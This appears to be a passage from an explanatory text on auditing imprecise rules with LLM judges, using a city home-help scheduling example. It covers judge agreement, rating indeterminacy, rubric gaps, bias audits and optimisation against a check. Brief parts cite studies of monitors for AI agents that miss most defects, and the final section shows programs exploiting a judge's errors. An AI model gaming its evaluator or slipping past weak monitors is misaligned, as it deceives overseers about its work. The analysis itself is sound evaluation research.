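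### Three models and one rulebook

LLM judges cost far less than psychiatrists, and developers already use them on very long lists of imprecise constraints. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, three models read the whole document and judged whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1% of the answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5% and o3 to 35.5%. (An objection here includes a verdict of "ambiguous".)

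| Pair of judges | Same verdict |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.52% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.39% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.84% |

These figures look better than they are, since two judges who tossed coins would also agree half the time. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement, which averages 72% over the three pairs. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The judges objected to 40% of the answers on average. Two judges who each objected to 40% at random would both object in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of cases and both approve in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, so Pₑ is 52%. Kappa is therefore (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42, which means the judges achieved about 42% of the possible agreement beyond chance.

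Zhang and colleagues had generated the requests to force a trade-off between two values, so ordinary requests would probably produce more agreement. They found that most disagreements came from different readings of the document rather than from oversights. In one case, a parent with religious objections asked for a home science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. The course was compliant according to o3, because nothing in it was false. Claude rated it a violation on the grounds that leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. In another case, a model used a made-up example to explain how banks assess loans. Claude accepted the educational framing, but o3 flagged the lack of a disclaimer about financial advice. Claude flagged more responses overall, but making it uniformly more lenient would not correct for that, because o3 was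 stricter in some cases.

The measured violation rate depends heavily on how the judges' verdicts are combined. The researchers looked at requests on which five OpenAI models had answered very differently, and measured how often all five answers violated the document. This happened for 9.7% of these requests when a violation required a majority of the judges, and for 49.4% when one judge's objection was enough. If a city reported a figure like this, the public would need to know the voting rule to interpret it.

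Agreement between judges would not prove them right either. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models against documents of this kind. When each developer's own model judged that developer's models against its own document, it rated an average of about 82% of answers compliant for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. But nearly all the models did badly on one OpenAI statement about preventing imminent harm, which told the assistant to step in when someone was in danger, but also to avoid prescribing a solution, admit its lack of training and stick to generic advice. The judges failed answers that explained how to give CPR.

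Ahmed and colleagues blame both the wording of the statement and the judges, who followed its narrow terms and lost sight of its purpose. If every judge reads the statement that way, kappa will be perfect even though the answers most likely to save a life all fail. So the city should have someone read the judges' reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree.

### The same judge, ten times

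A single judge model can also give different answers to the same question, because language models usually pick each word partly at random. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 judge models score the same chatbot answers ten times each. The most consistent models gave their most frequent score 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent 40% to 50%. Star ratings like those that the planning tool *U-Define* shows its users could therefore change when the same plan is rated again. The models tested were fairly small open ones, and newer judges may well be more consistent.

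The scores also bunched near the top of the scale. Each prompt came with two answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 3 70B scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1% of pairs and at least as high in 92.6%, so it gave both answers the same score in 42.5% of pairs. The judges scored one answer at a time, and most answers look good when there is nothing to compare them with.

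One can remove the randomness by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gives each, instead of using the score it prints. If a judge gives a probability of 0.1 to a score of 3, 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.3 to a score of 5, the weighted average is 0.3 + 2.4 + 1.5 = 4.2 every time. In most tests of predicting which of two answers people or GPT-4 preferred, these averages did as well as the printed scores or better. The drawback for the city is that the average doesn't show whether a case is doubtful. A judge that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5 gets the same average, 3.0, as a judge that puts all of it on 3.

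Asking the same judge repeatedly cannot correct its tendency to be harsh or mild. Apollo Research (2026), an AI safety organisation, planted failures in AI coding sessions and had models rate how serious the failures were across 2,904 sessions. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to be harsher than other models, and Claude Sonnet and Opus milder. Combining different models worked better than asking one model repeatedly, which makes sense because asking a harsh judge ten times gives a reliable estimate of a harsh score. Combining judges is a good idea when they are all estimating the same thing, but when they apply different meanings of "fair", it repeats the mistake of averaging psychiatrists A and C.

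### When both verdicts are right

Organisations usually test LLM judges by having several people rate each case, treating the majority verdict as the correct answer, and ranking the judges by how often they match it. This method assumes that each case has one correct answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a case has no single correct answer because the criteria allow more than one reasonable reading.

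If ten supervisors judge the 9:40 visit and split five to five, their ticks on the form don't show why. Five may be sure that the visit respected the wish and five sure that it did not, in which case they hold different standards and the council may need to choose between those standards. Or all ten may think that either verdict would be reasonable, and each picked one because the form had only two boxes. In that case they agree that the visit is borderline.

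Guerdan and colleagues call the two-box form forced choice. They propose having raters instead mark every verdict they would accept, which together form a response set. They prove that one can work out the response sets from forced choices only if the form has an option for each possible set, such as a third box that raters are told to tick whenever both verdicts are reasonable. Otherwise, infinitely many patterns of opinion fit the same ticks, however many ticks one collects.

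This can turn the ranking of judges upside down. Take 100 visits and two LLM judges, X and Y, with invented verdicts:

| Visits | Supervisors would accept | Supervisors tick, if forced | X would accept | X ticks, if forced | Y accepts and ticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | respected | respected | respected | respected | respected |
| 30 | either | respected | either | breached | respected |
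| 5 | breached | breached | breached | breached | breached |
| 5 | breached | breached | breached | breached | respected |

X assesses every visit exactly as the supervisors do, but when it must choose one verdict, it resolves doubt in favour of the family, while the supervisors resolve it in favour of the program. On these forced choices, X matches the supervisors on 70 visits and Y on 95, so Y does better on the usual test. But suppose the city wants to apologise to every family whose visit could reasonably count as a breach. X identifies all 40 of these visits if it can mark both verdicts, and Y identifies five.

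When disciplining a helper, the city might want the opposite policy and count only the ten clear breaches. Response sets allow both policies because whoever uses the verdicts can decide how to count the doubtful cases. With forced choice, the rater has already decided, and nobody can tell which cases were doubtful.

Guerdan and colleagues ran the comparison on 11 rating tasks, such as whether a comment is toxic or a summary agrees with its source. In the published version, which used nine commercial models, they found that judges chosen by forced choice performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, Mistral Small matched people's decisions about what to filter out for toxicity better than any other judge, but the usual test ranked it seventh. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in the usual test but was 30% less consistent with those decisions.

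The "true" ranking in these experiments rests on an assumption about how often someone who ticked one verdict would also have accepted the other, because the existing data contained only people's forced choices. The researchers tried a range of rates based on what the models did when asked both ways. For the fluency of summaries, three models' rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.53. When the assumed rate was below about 0.2, the best forced-choice measure, which compares the full distribution of ticks rather than only the majority verdict, did nearly as well as response sets. The experiments therefore show that the usual test can go badly wrong, but not that it usually does.

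A city can find out for itself with fairly little effort. In the experiments, having people rate 100 cases in both ways was enough to recover most of the advantage. Marking every acceptable verdict takes a supervisor more thought than ticking one. The third box also needs a clear instruction, or some supervisors will use it for "I don't know" and others for "I'd rather not say".

### When the rubric does not decide

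The third box records that a rater finds a case open. It is harder to test whether what the council has laid down really leaves the case open. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate this for rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. The calculation extends the method of trying every cut-off for "around nine", but tries weights instead of cut-offs.

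In their example, someone asks how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus, and mentions that walking is free. Answer B gives one short recommendation. The rubric has four criteria but does not specify how much each one counts. The last two columns show two weightings that fit it equally well:

| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
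| Mentions the cost | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 under the first weighting, and B wins by the same margin under the second. Nobody has misread either answer, so reading them more carefully would not resolve the difference.

In general, let xₖ be +1 if only A passes criterion k, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they do equally well. For weights wₖ that add up to 1, A's lead is

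w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The test calculates A's lowest and highest lead over B across all admissible weightings. A wins under every weighting if the lowest lead is above zero, and B wins under every weighting if the highest is below zero. Otherwise the rubric does not determine a winner, as in the campus question, where the lead ranges from −0.4 to +0.4. Pan and colleagues say a verdict has "specification support" when it holds under every admissible weighting.

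The city can adapt the test to a single visit by setting a pass mark. Suppose the criteria are that the visit starts on time, the family is warned of any change, and the helper is someone they know. Each criterion may carry a weight from 0.2 to 0.6, and a visit respects the family's wishes if it scores at least 0.5. If a familiar helper arrives late but the family was warned, the visit loses only the weight of punctuality. Its score lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so it could pass or fail. If the council then declares that punctuality may count for at most 0.4, the score is at least 0.6 and the visit passes. This verdict is sound, but the record should state that it follows from the council's new declaration and not from the original list.

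Pan and colleagues call such a declaration an explicit completion. The opposite is silent value completion, in which a judge names a winner that the rubric does not support and omits the premise that would justify the choice. Completing the rubric is defensible, because judges are there to fill gaps and the council may have left the weights open on purpose, as lawmakers do when they write a standard. These reasons don't justify doing so silently, because the family can dispute a premise such as "punctuality matters most" only if the judge states it.

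### Do LLM judges notice?

To test whether models recognise an undecided case, Pan and colleagues first replaced the two answers with a list, so that the model could not misread the answers. The list showed, for each of five criteria, whether A was better, B was better, or they were the same. The prompt gave a complete rule. The model should choose an answer only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and reply "underdetermined" if each answer was better on something. The prompt forbade weights, priorities and majority votes.

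Six open models, with step-by-step reasoning switched off or unavailable, handled all 2,855 cases without a conflict correctly. In the 1,345 cases with a conflict, they named a winner anyway, at rates from 9% (Mistral Small) to 81% (GLM-4-9B). The researchers then swapped the labels A and B. GLM-4-9B often chose the same letter again, and therefore the other answer, which suggests that its choice did not depend on the merits. Across all six models, 577 choices stayed with the same answer after the swap, and all of them favored the answer that was ahead on more criteria, so the models had fallen back on the majority vote that the prompt forbade.

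Reasoning almost eliminated the fault. Three models with reasoning switched on broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgements of conflicts. They also got every clear case right, so they were not avoiding the fault by calling everything undecided.

That test supplied both the rule and the facts, which real judges seldom have. Pan and colleagues therefore gave GPT-6.1-sol, a strong commercial model, whole answers to read. A program had written these answers to simple tasks, such as which of two numbers is larger, so the researchers knew which criteria each answer met. When the prompt included the rule, the model never named a winner in 400 judgements where the criteria conflicted. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, it named one in 176 of 400. In 119 of these (29.8% of all the conflicts), it gave no premise for its choice, although its own notes showed that the criteria conflicted. The required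 answer format also changed between the two prompts, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

The same model stated its premises more often when judging real chatbot answers. It named a winner in 36 cases where it had also reported a conflict, and stated a premise in 29 of them. The sample is small, but it suggests that the 29.8% figure does not show how often the fault occurs in ordinary use. A simple precaution is to put the rule for conflicts in the prompt. A city that has no such rule can at least instruct the judge to reply that the criteria conflict.

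Even an explicit rule leaves the judge to decide how each option does on the criteria. The researchers took 23 pairs of chatbot answers where four people agreed exactly on which answer was more helpful, which more truthful and which less harmful, and where these criteria favoured different answers. The rule therefore required a verdict of "underdetermined". GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of its 45 valid judgements. In all 16 it had followed the rule, but it had rated the answers differently from the four people and so found no conflict between the criteria. A home-help judge could do the same by deciding that 9:40 was on time, which would leave nothing to weigh against the warning and the familiar helper.

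### Whose verdict is it meant to be?

A verdict can follow strictly from the rubric and still misrepresent the opinion it is supposed to reflect. Pan and colleagues call the third requirement, that the verdict match that opinion, target agreement. They tested it without a language model, using records in which people had compared chatbot answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and also picked an overall winner. When they applied the rule to a person's own ratings of the three criteria, the result contradicted that person's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%). When they used the average of three other people's ratings instead, the result contradicted the person's choice in 780 cases (28.8%). The gap was about the same size when they used just one other person's ratings, so averaging did not cause it.

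Most of the disagreement about the winner thus came from how people saw the criteria. If the constraint is to respect the families' wishes, a supervisor who fills in "familiar helper" and "enough warning" without asking the families may apply the council's weights correctly and still be wrong about more than a quarter of them. The city should therefore ask each family about these criteria. For "fair", the intended judge may instead be the council.

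The same requirement makes it possible to measure how reliable verdicts are when they depend on a declared premise. In a second set of 30,425 comparisons, people had rated four criteria and chosen a winner. A rule that chose an answer only if it was worse on no criterion settled 78.0% of them, so "the rubric does not decide" need not be the usual outcome. Pan and colleagues then declared that each criterion must carry a weight between 0.2 and 0.4. An answer that was ahead on three criteria and behind on one now won, because the three had a combined weight of at least 0.6 and the one had a weight of at most 0.4. This settled another 2.5% of the comparisons. The added verdicts contradicted the person's own choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for the others. That rate is still low, but a city that quoted only the overall figure would not see that these verdicts were more doubtful than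 the rest.

The test assumes that a gain on one criterion can make up for a loss on another, so the home help supervisor has to check any hard constraint, such as the one on frail people, separately and first. Every conflict is undecided if the council admits every possible weighting, but if it admits only equal weights, the answer that is ahead on more criteria wins, and only ties such as the campus question stay undecided.

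### What to write down

A verdict of "respected" or "breached" does not give enough information to be checked. The supervisor should also record the facts she relied on, the readings of the constraint she considered admissible, and whether the verdict is the same under all of them. If it is not, she should record that the constraint does not decide the case. If the city still needs a decision, the entry should state the extra premise, who had the authority to add it, and the person or body whose judgement the verdict is meant to match.

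With the five cut-offs that officials accepted earlier for "around nine", the entry for the disputed visit might read: "The visit began at 9:40. That is too late under the cut-offs of 9:10, 9:20 and 9:30 but in time under 9:45 and 9:55, so the case is doubtful. It is counted as a breach because the council has ruled that doubtful cases go in the family's favour." A colleague who disagrees can point to the part she disputes. If she disputes the start time, it can be checked in the log. If she disputes the doubt, she and the person who wrote the entry disagree about whether 9:45 is still "around nine". If she disputes counting a doubtful case as a breach, she disagrees with the council's ruling.

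## How can a system's whole record be audited?

An entry like the one for the 9:40 visit lets a colleague check a single decision. But the city makes about 5,200 visits a year, and the council will want to know how often the program broke the constraint and whether it treated some people worse than others. Reading the entries one at a time would be slow, and for some constraints it would not reveal a breach.

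### Patterns and single cases

Suppose the program schedules 50 visits a week in each of two districts, and 8% of visits start late in the north but only 4% in the south. In a typical week, four visits are late in the north and two in the south. Each has an ordinary explanation, such as traffic, and the gap could easily be chance. Over a year, the totals are 208 and 104, a gap about six times as large as chance would typically produce. As with the nine o'clock visit that always went to the same household, no single decision looks unfair, so a supervisor has to compare the districts and then ask whether there is a good reason for the difference.

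Auditors have to find individual violations of the ban on leaving frail people without help for dangerously long. If one man lies on the floor for two days, the average for the year hardly changes, and good care for everyone else does not make up for it.

*Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* (Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett, 2023) describes a similar division between researchers who study fairness and those who study ethical planning. Fairness researchers usually compare error rates across whole groups of people. Ethical planning researchers ask whether a program follows its rules in every situation, which in principle means inspecting what it would do in each one. In practice, they often spot-check situations where the program's aims conflict, or calculate its chance of reaching a particular bad state. Nashed and colleagues consider these checks prone to error because the bad states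 are hard to list in full. They also think ethical planning researchers could learn from fairness audits, which might reveal, for example, that a program managing a power grid cuts off some kinds of neighbourhood more often than others.

### The arithmetic of an imperfect judge

An LLM judge could read the whole record. Suppose the record covers 10,000 visits, about two years' work, and 2% of them breached the constraint. The judge catches 80% of the breaches and wrongly flags 10% of the other visits.

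| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Other visits | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,140 | 8,860 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 11.4% of the visits, nearly six times the true rate, and only 14% of its flags are right. The flags still reduce the supervisor's work, since fewer than 0.5% of the unflagged visits are breaches. But a newspaper would be badly wrong to report that 11% of visits breach the council's promise.

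If the city knows how often the judge errs, it can work backwards to the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) starts from the two ways in which a flag can arise:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Here θ is the true rate of breaches, p the share of visits flagged, q₁ the share of breaches the judge catches, and q₀ the share of other visits it correctly passes. Solving for θ gives

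θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

In the example this is (0.114 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.014 / 0.7, or 2%. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges. It corrects the rate but doesn't identify which flags are wrong.

The city can only estimate the judge's error rates by having supervisors check some visits by hand, and small errors in those estimates can greatly change the calculated breach rate. If the judge flags 9% of compliant visits, the same overall flag rate of 11.4% implies that 3.4% of visits were breaches. If it flags 11% of them, only 0.6% were. To estimate the false-alarm rate to within one percentage point, supervisors would have to check about 3,500 compliant visits. With that much checking, they would hardly need the judge, because checking 3,500 randomly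 chosen visits would give them the breach rate directly, to within half a percentage point.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, and also considers a method that starts from the hand-checked visits:

estimate = breach rate in the sample + λ × (flag rate in the whole record − flag rate in the sample)

Suppose supervisors check 500 random visits and find 12 breaches, or 2.4%. The judge flags 12.4% of this sample but only 11.4% of the whole record, so the sample was probably slightly worse than average, and the estimate should come down a little. The multiplier λ sets the size of the adjustment. Its best value for this judge is about 0.14, which lowers the estimate to 2.3%. Using the judge improves precision about as much as checking another 50 visits by hand.

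Rare breaches are even harder to count. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to find pregnancies mentioned in police reports of car crashes, notes that when about one record in a thousand is a real case, even a very good classifier produces more false alarms than true finds, and the corrected count becomes meaningless. The study applied the correction only to reports picked out by a first search, about 78% of which were real cases. For frail people, the city could search the log for long gaps between visits and have a nurse review each gap. This would still miss anyone whose helper logged a visit that never took place.

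A low flag rate can mislead too. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that monitored AI agents handling customers' transactions and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect. If such a judge flags one case in ten, the true rate of defective cases could be from 29% to 56%, though the paper offers this only as a rough illustration. If the judge flags almost no cases, the city has still learned very little about how many are defective.

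If the judge's error rates differ between groups, they can create a false pattern. Suppose 2% of visits are breaches in both districts and the judge catches 80% of them, but it wrongly flags 10% of compliant visits in the north and 14% in the south. It will flag 11.4% of northern visits and 15.3% of southern ones, so the south will appear worse off. The city therefore needs separate error rates for each group it compares. It should also measure them again when it replaces the scheduling program, unless it has reason to think the judge makes the same mistakes on the new schedules.

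### A range instead of a rate

So far every visit has been either a breach or not. Suppose instead that 200 of the 10,000 visits are clear breaches, 500 are borderline and 9,300 are clearly fine. The judge flags 80% of the clear breaches, half of the borderline visits and 10% of the rest, which makes 1,340 flags, or 13.4% of all visits.

Before the supervisors can measure the judge's error rates, they have to decide whether to count the borderline visits as breaches. If these visits count, the judge catches 410 of 700 breaches (58.6%) and wrongly flags 10% of the other visits, and the formula gives a true breach rate of 7%. If they do not count, the judge catches 80% of the breaches and wrongly flags 12% of the other visits, and the formula gives 2% from the same flags.

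A council ruling on doubtful cases will narrow the range from 2% to 7%. Checking more visits will not, so the range differs from a margin of error. If doubtful cases are decided in the family's favour, as in the entry for the 9:40 visit, the figure is 7%. Until the council rules, the city should publish both numbers, because otherwise an official who wants to look good will truthfully quote only 2%, and a critic will just as truthfully quote only 7%.

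### Evidence besides outcomes

Auditors can also look at how the program reached its decisions. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, distinguish audits of a program's effects, its code and the rationale behind its decisions, and recommend combining all three. They also want organisations to log the steps they took in designing the program, so that others can trace them later.

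A program's recorded reasons show its stated interpretation of a constraint. An auditor might find that two families asked for "around nine", and the program told one that 9:40 was near enough and the other that it was too late. However, a language model can write a plausible reason for a choice it made on other grounds. Some software instead calculates how much each input contributed to a result, but Mökander and colleagues warn that this may miss a protected characteristic that affects the result through a proxy, such as a postcode.

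Procedure is easier to check than fairness. There is a definite answer to whether the program used the published cut-off, phoned the family about the delay and sent doubtful cases to a supervisor, even when the constraint is imprecise. But a program can follow every step and still produce an unfair schedule, and a missed step, such as not phoning a family that was happy with the new time, may not make the schedule unfair.

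Complaints and appeals bring in facts that the city's log lacks, for example that a helper came but left after five minutes. But they are poor evidence of how common a problem is. If 30 families appeal and 18 win, the city has found 18 bad decisions, but it can't conclude that 60% of all its decisions are bad, because families tend to appeal when they have a good case. It also can't infer from a lack of complaints that the other visits went well, because some people cannot easily use a phone, and families in the north won't complain about a pattern they have never seen.

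One way round this is to collect reports from everyone affected. In September 2026 New York City reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over alleged breaches of the city's labour laws. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), DoorDash must set up a system that lets workers send details of their trips directly to the city, whose analysts can then look for violations themselves.

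An auditor can also run the same case twice with one detail changed. If moving a household's address from the north to the south gets it a punctual visit, the address made a difference, and the auditor can learn this without defining "fair". She still has to judge whether the address should matter. With a language model, she also has to run each version many times, since the answer may change by chance. The test fails for characteristics that aren't among the program's inputs. Smart Check, for example, flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, but changing an applicant's nationality could not have altered the score.

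### Auditing against a principle

Mökander and colleagues define ethics-based auditing as a structured process for assessing whether a person, organisation or system has behaved consistently with relevant principles or norms. Somebody has to supply those principles. An audit can help establish whether a city follows its own policy, but not which of several conflicting interpretations of "fair" should take priority. Mökander and colleagues point out that ethical guidelines often hide unresolved disputes about such words.

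They answer that, in an audit, the choice of definition matters less than whether the organisation publicly states and justifies it. An auditor can therefore do useful work even when the council has only said "be fair". She can work out that the program's schedules fit equal shares much better than priority for need, and ask the councillors whether they meant that.

Openness is a weaker safeguard if the organisation can choose its definition after seeing the results. Mökander and colleagues use the term "ethics shopping" for picking principles to justify what one already does, and they hope audits will discourage it by forcing organisations to state their principles publicly. That would work better if the council had to state its definition before the program's first week.

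They mention two further limits that remain whichever definition is chosen. Slow, indirect harm is difficult to measure, and reducing social life to numbers loses local knowledge. For example, a family that never gets the morning visit it wants may stop asking for one, and the program will then appear from the log to meet the family's wishes every time.

### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is an example of a legislature turning a broad aim into a test. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (*Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023), employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if it has been audited for bias and they have given the required notices. News reports at the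 time said companies would have to prove their software was free of racism and sexism.

Auditors divide one group's selection rate by another's to get an "impact ratio". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. Auditors calculate these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these. The law does not cover age or disability, and it sets no minimum ratio. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* adds that employers need not act on a bad result.

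For tools that give scores, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the ratio of the two shares is 1. If the employer interviews only the ten highest scorers and nine of them are men, women are one ninth as likely as men to get an interview, but the published audit does not show this disparity.

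Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits, published in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule. But an employer can rely on an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, because auditors may pool data from several employers. Auditors may also use test data when real data are scarce, and in at least one audit the applicants' scores came from a random number generator.

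Missing data were a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the auditors did not know the sex or race of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group, and that the tool had selected either none or all of them. If the example included another 100 applicants of unknown sex, the women's selection rate could be as low as 40 / 200 or as high as 140 / 200, and their ratio anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure would be 28%. Better records would narrow this range, unlike the range for borderline visits.

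Few employers published audits. Gerchick and colleagues found them for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies, although over 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, according to an industry report. The rest may still have complied with the law, because it covers only tools that replace human judgement or outweigh every other criterion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

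The city hardly enforced the test, although a precise test should be easy to enforce. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints, yet 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department. Evidence about procedure was useful here because the small number of known breaches reflected how the department looked for them.

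The department accepted most of the recommendations. It has since gained a more aggressive commissioner and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In autumn 2026 it issued a policy statement warning companies about harmful uses of algorithms. WilmerHale's November 2026 survey of the department's recent work lists Local Law 144 among the laws it enforces but describes no case brought under that law.

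The published ratios may matter more in state courts. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to say expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, even if nobody intended that effect. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related, that the business needs it, and that no less discriminatory practice would do. A court can therefore consider whether there is a good reason for a low ratio, a question the city's audit leaves out.

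### What the auditors of Smart Check could see

Amsterdam was unusually open about its welfare program, immediately handing over code and documents when Lighthouse Reports asked for them in January 2023. By contrast, Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its own program disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

Even so, European data protection law prevented Amsterdam from giving the journalists individual applicants' records. Over eight months, the journalists designed tests that the city ran on its own computers, returning only totals. For each group, the city reported how many applications the program had rightly or wrongly flagged, and how many it had rightly or wrongly passed. The groups were defined by sex, age, citizenship and parenthood, and the figures covered the program before and after its correction.

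An auditor can use such totals to calculate every fairness measure the city had considered, but not to examine a group that nobody asked about. For example, she cannot work out how the program treated women without Dutch citizenship from one table for women and another for people without Dutch citizenship. She also cannot reread a doubtful file to see whether the applicant deserved investigation.

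The journalists also had to trust the city, which could have sent them wrong or invented numbers. They saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with internal reports that the city had not published. They were more concerned that the city could not fully reproduce its own work. It could not recreate how past cases had originally been split between training the program and testing it. Its new figures for the corrected program also differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding error, though the conclusions were substantially the same.

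Lighthouse Reports still regards this arrangement as a possible model for auditing public programs while protecting privacy. Mökander and colleagues suggest giving outside auditors secure access to the private data, but note that most auditing schemes do not yet protect people's data from the auditors. Such access would let auditors reread files and form their own groups. Amsterdam could have avoided one of the difficulties more simply, by saving a list of the cases it used for training.

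During the 2023 pilot, the program replaced all of the caseworkers' initial screening, so there were also no human decisions from the same months to compare it with. No kind of access could fill that gap afterwards. If caseworkers had kept screening a random tenth of the applications, the city would have known whether the program was treating people worse than caseworkers would have.

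## What happens when a system is optimised against the check?

An audit can show how often a program breached a constraint if the check did not influence how the program made its schedules. It may no longer do so once the city uses an LLM judge to choose between schedules or to train the program, because both uses favour schedules that pass the check, whether or not they are any better.

### Settling at the boundary

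Suppose each minute that a visit starts after nine saves one point in travel, and each visit that the judge flags as late costs 60 points. The judge never flags a 9:10 start and flags almost every 10:00 start, but its verdicts vary in between:

| Start | Travel saved | Chance of a flag | Expected cost of flags | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:10 | 10 | 0% | 0 | 10 |
| 9:20 | 20 | 5% | 3 | 17 |
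| 9:30 | 30 | 20% | 12 | **18** |
| 9:40 | 40 | 50% | 30 | 10 |
| 9:50 | 50 | 80% | 48 | 2 |
| 10:00 | 60 | 95% | 57 | 3 |

The program's net gain is highest for visits at 9:30, which is late under some of the cut-offs officials accept and in time under others. Any search for the highest net gain will therefore move as many visits to 9:30 as it can. If only one visit in 20 used to be borderline, the judge could handle those visits badly and still have a low overall error rate. Once most visits are borderline, that rate is no longer a good guide to how often the judge will be wrong.

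People who write for social media do the same thing. Search Engine Journal reports that Mark Zuckerberg explained that Facebook users engage more with posts that almost break the rules, even if they say they dislike them. Writers therefore have a reason to go "as close to the line as possible". Facebook responded by showing a post to fewer people the closer it came to the line, and Meta (2025), its parent company, describes doing this with profanity and gory images that break no rule. The city could similarly deduct slightly more than a point for every minute after nine, so that starting late would never raise the program's score. This works because anyone can measure minutes, but for "fair" the city would have to rely on the judge's estimate of how close a schedule is to the line.

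### Picking the judge's mistakes

The program might also draft 100 schedules and submit the one the judge scores highest. Suppose the drafts' true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is the true quality plus an unrelated error that follows the same curve. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 1.41 × 2.51, or 3.5, on average.

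Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each makes up half of the winner's score, and the winner's expected true quality is about 1.8. That is much better than a draft picked at random, which averages 0, but worse than the best draft, which averages 2.5. Drafting 10,000 schedules would raise the winner's score to about 5.4 and its quality to 2.7. If the judge's errors were twice as large, the winner among 100 drafts would score 5.6, but its quality would fall to 1.1.

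Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the general formula:

expected true lead = measured lead × s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the spread of true quality, e is the spread of the errors, and both leads are measured from the average draft.

Selecting versions by score can do real damage when most changes are harmful. Suppose a new version of the program is one point worse than the old one, and the comparison has a typical error of one point. The new version will look better about 16% of the time, and in those cases it will appear to have gained half a point on average. A city that keeps every version that scores better could therefore make its program worse while recording only gains.

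Hu and Tang had small language models rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions. Each model proposed four rewrites at a time and kept the best one if it scored higher than the current instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the proposals were real improvements, depending on the model and task. When every round used the same 16 test questions, the models' final scores on them were 13 to 20 percentage points above their accuracy on new questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

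Stricter rules for accepting a change did not produce better final results. Hu and Tang could remove the average exaggeration from the reported gain by scoring the first and last instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection, although single estimates were still off by about 6 points. These errors came from using too few questions, but adding questions would not correct the errors of a judge that misreads the same phrase every time.

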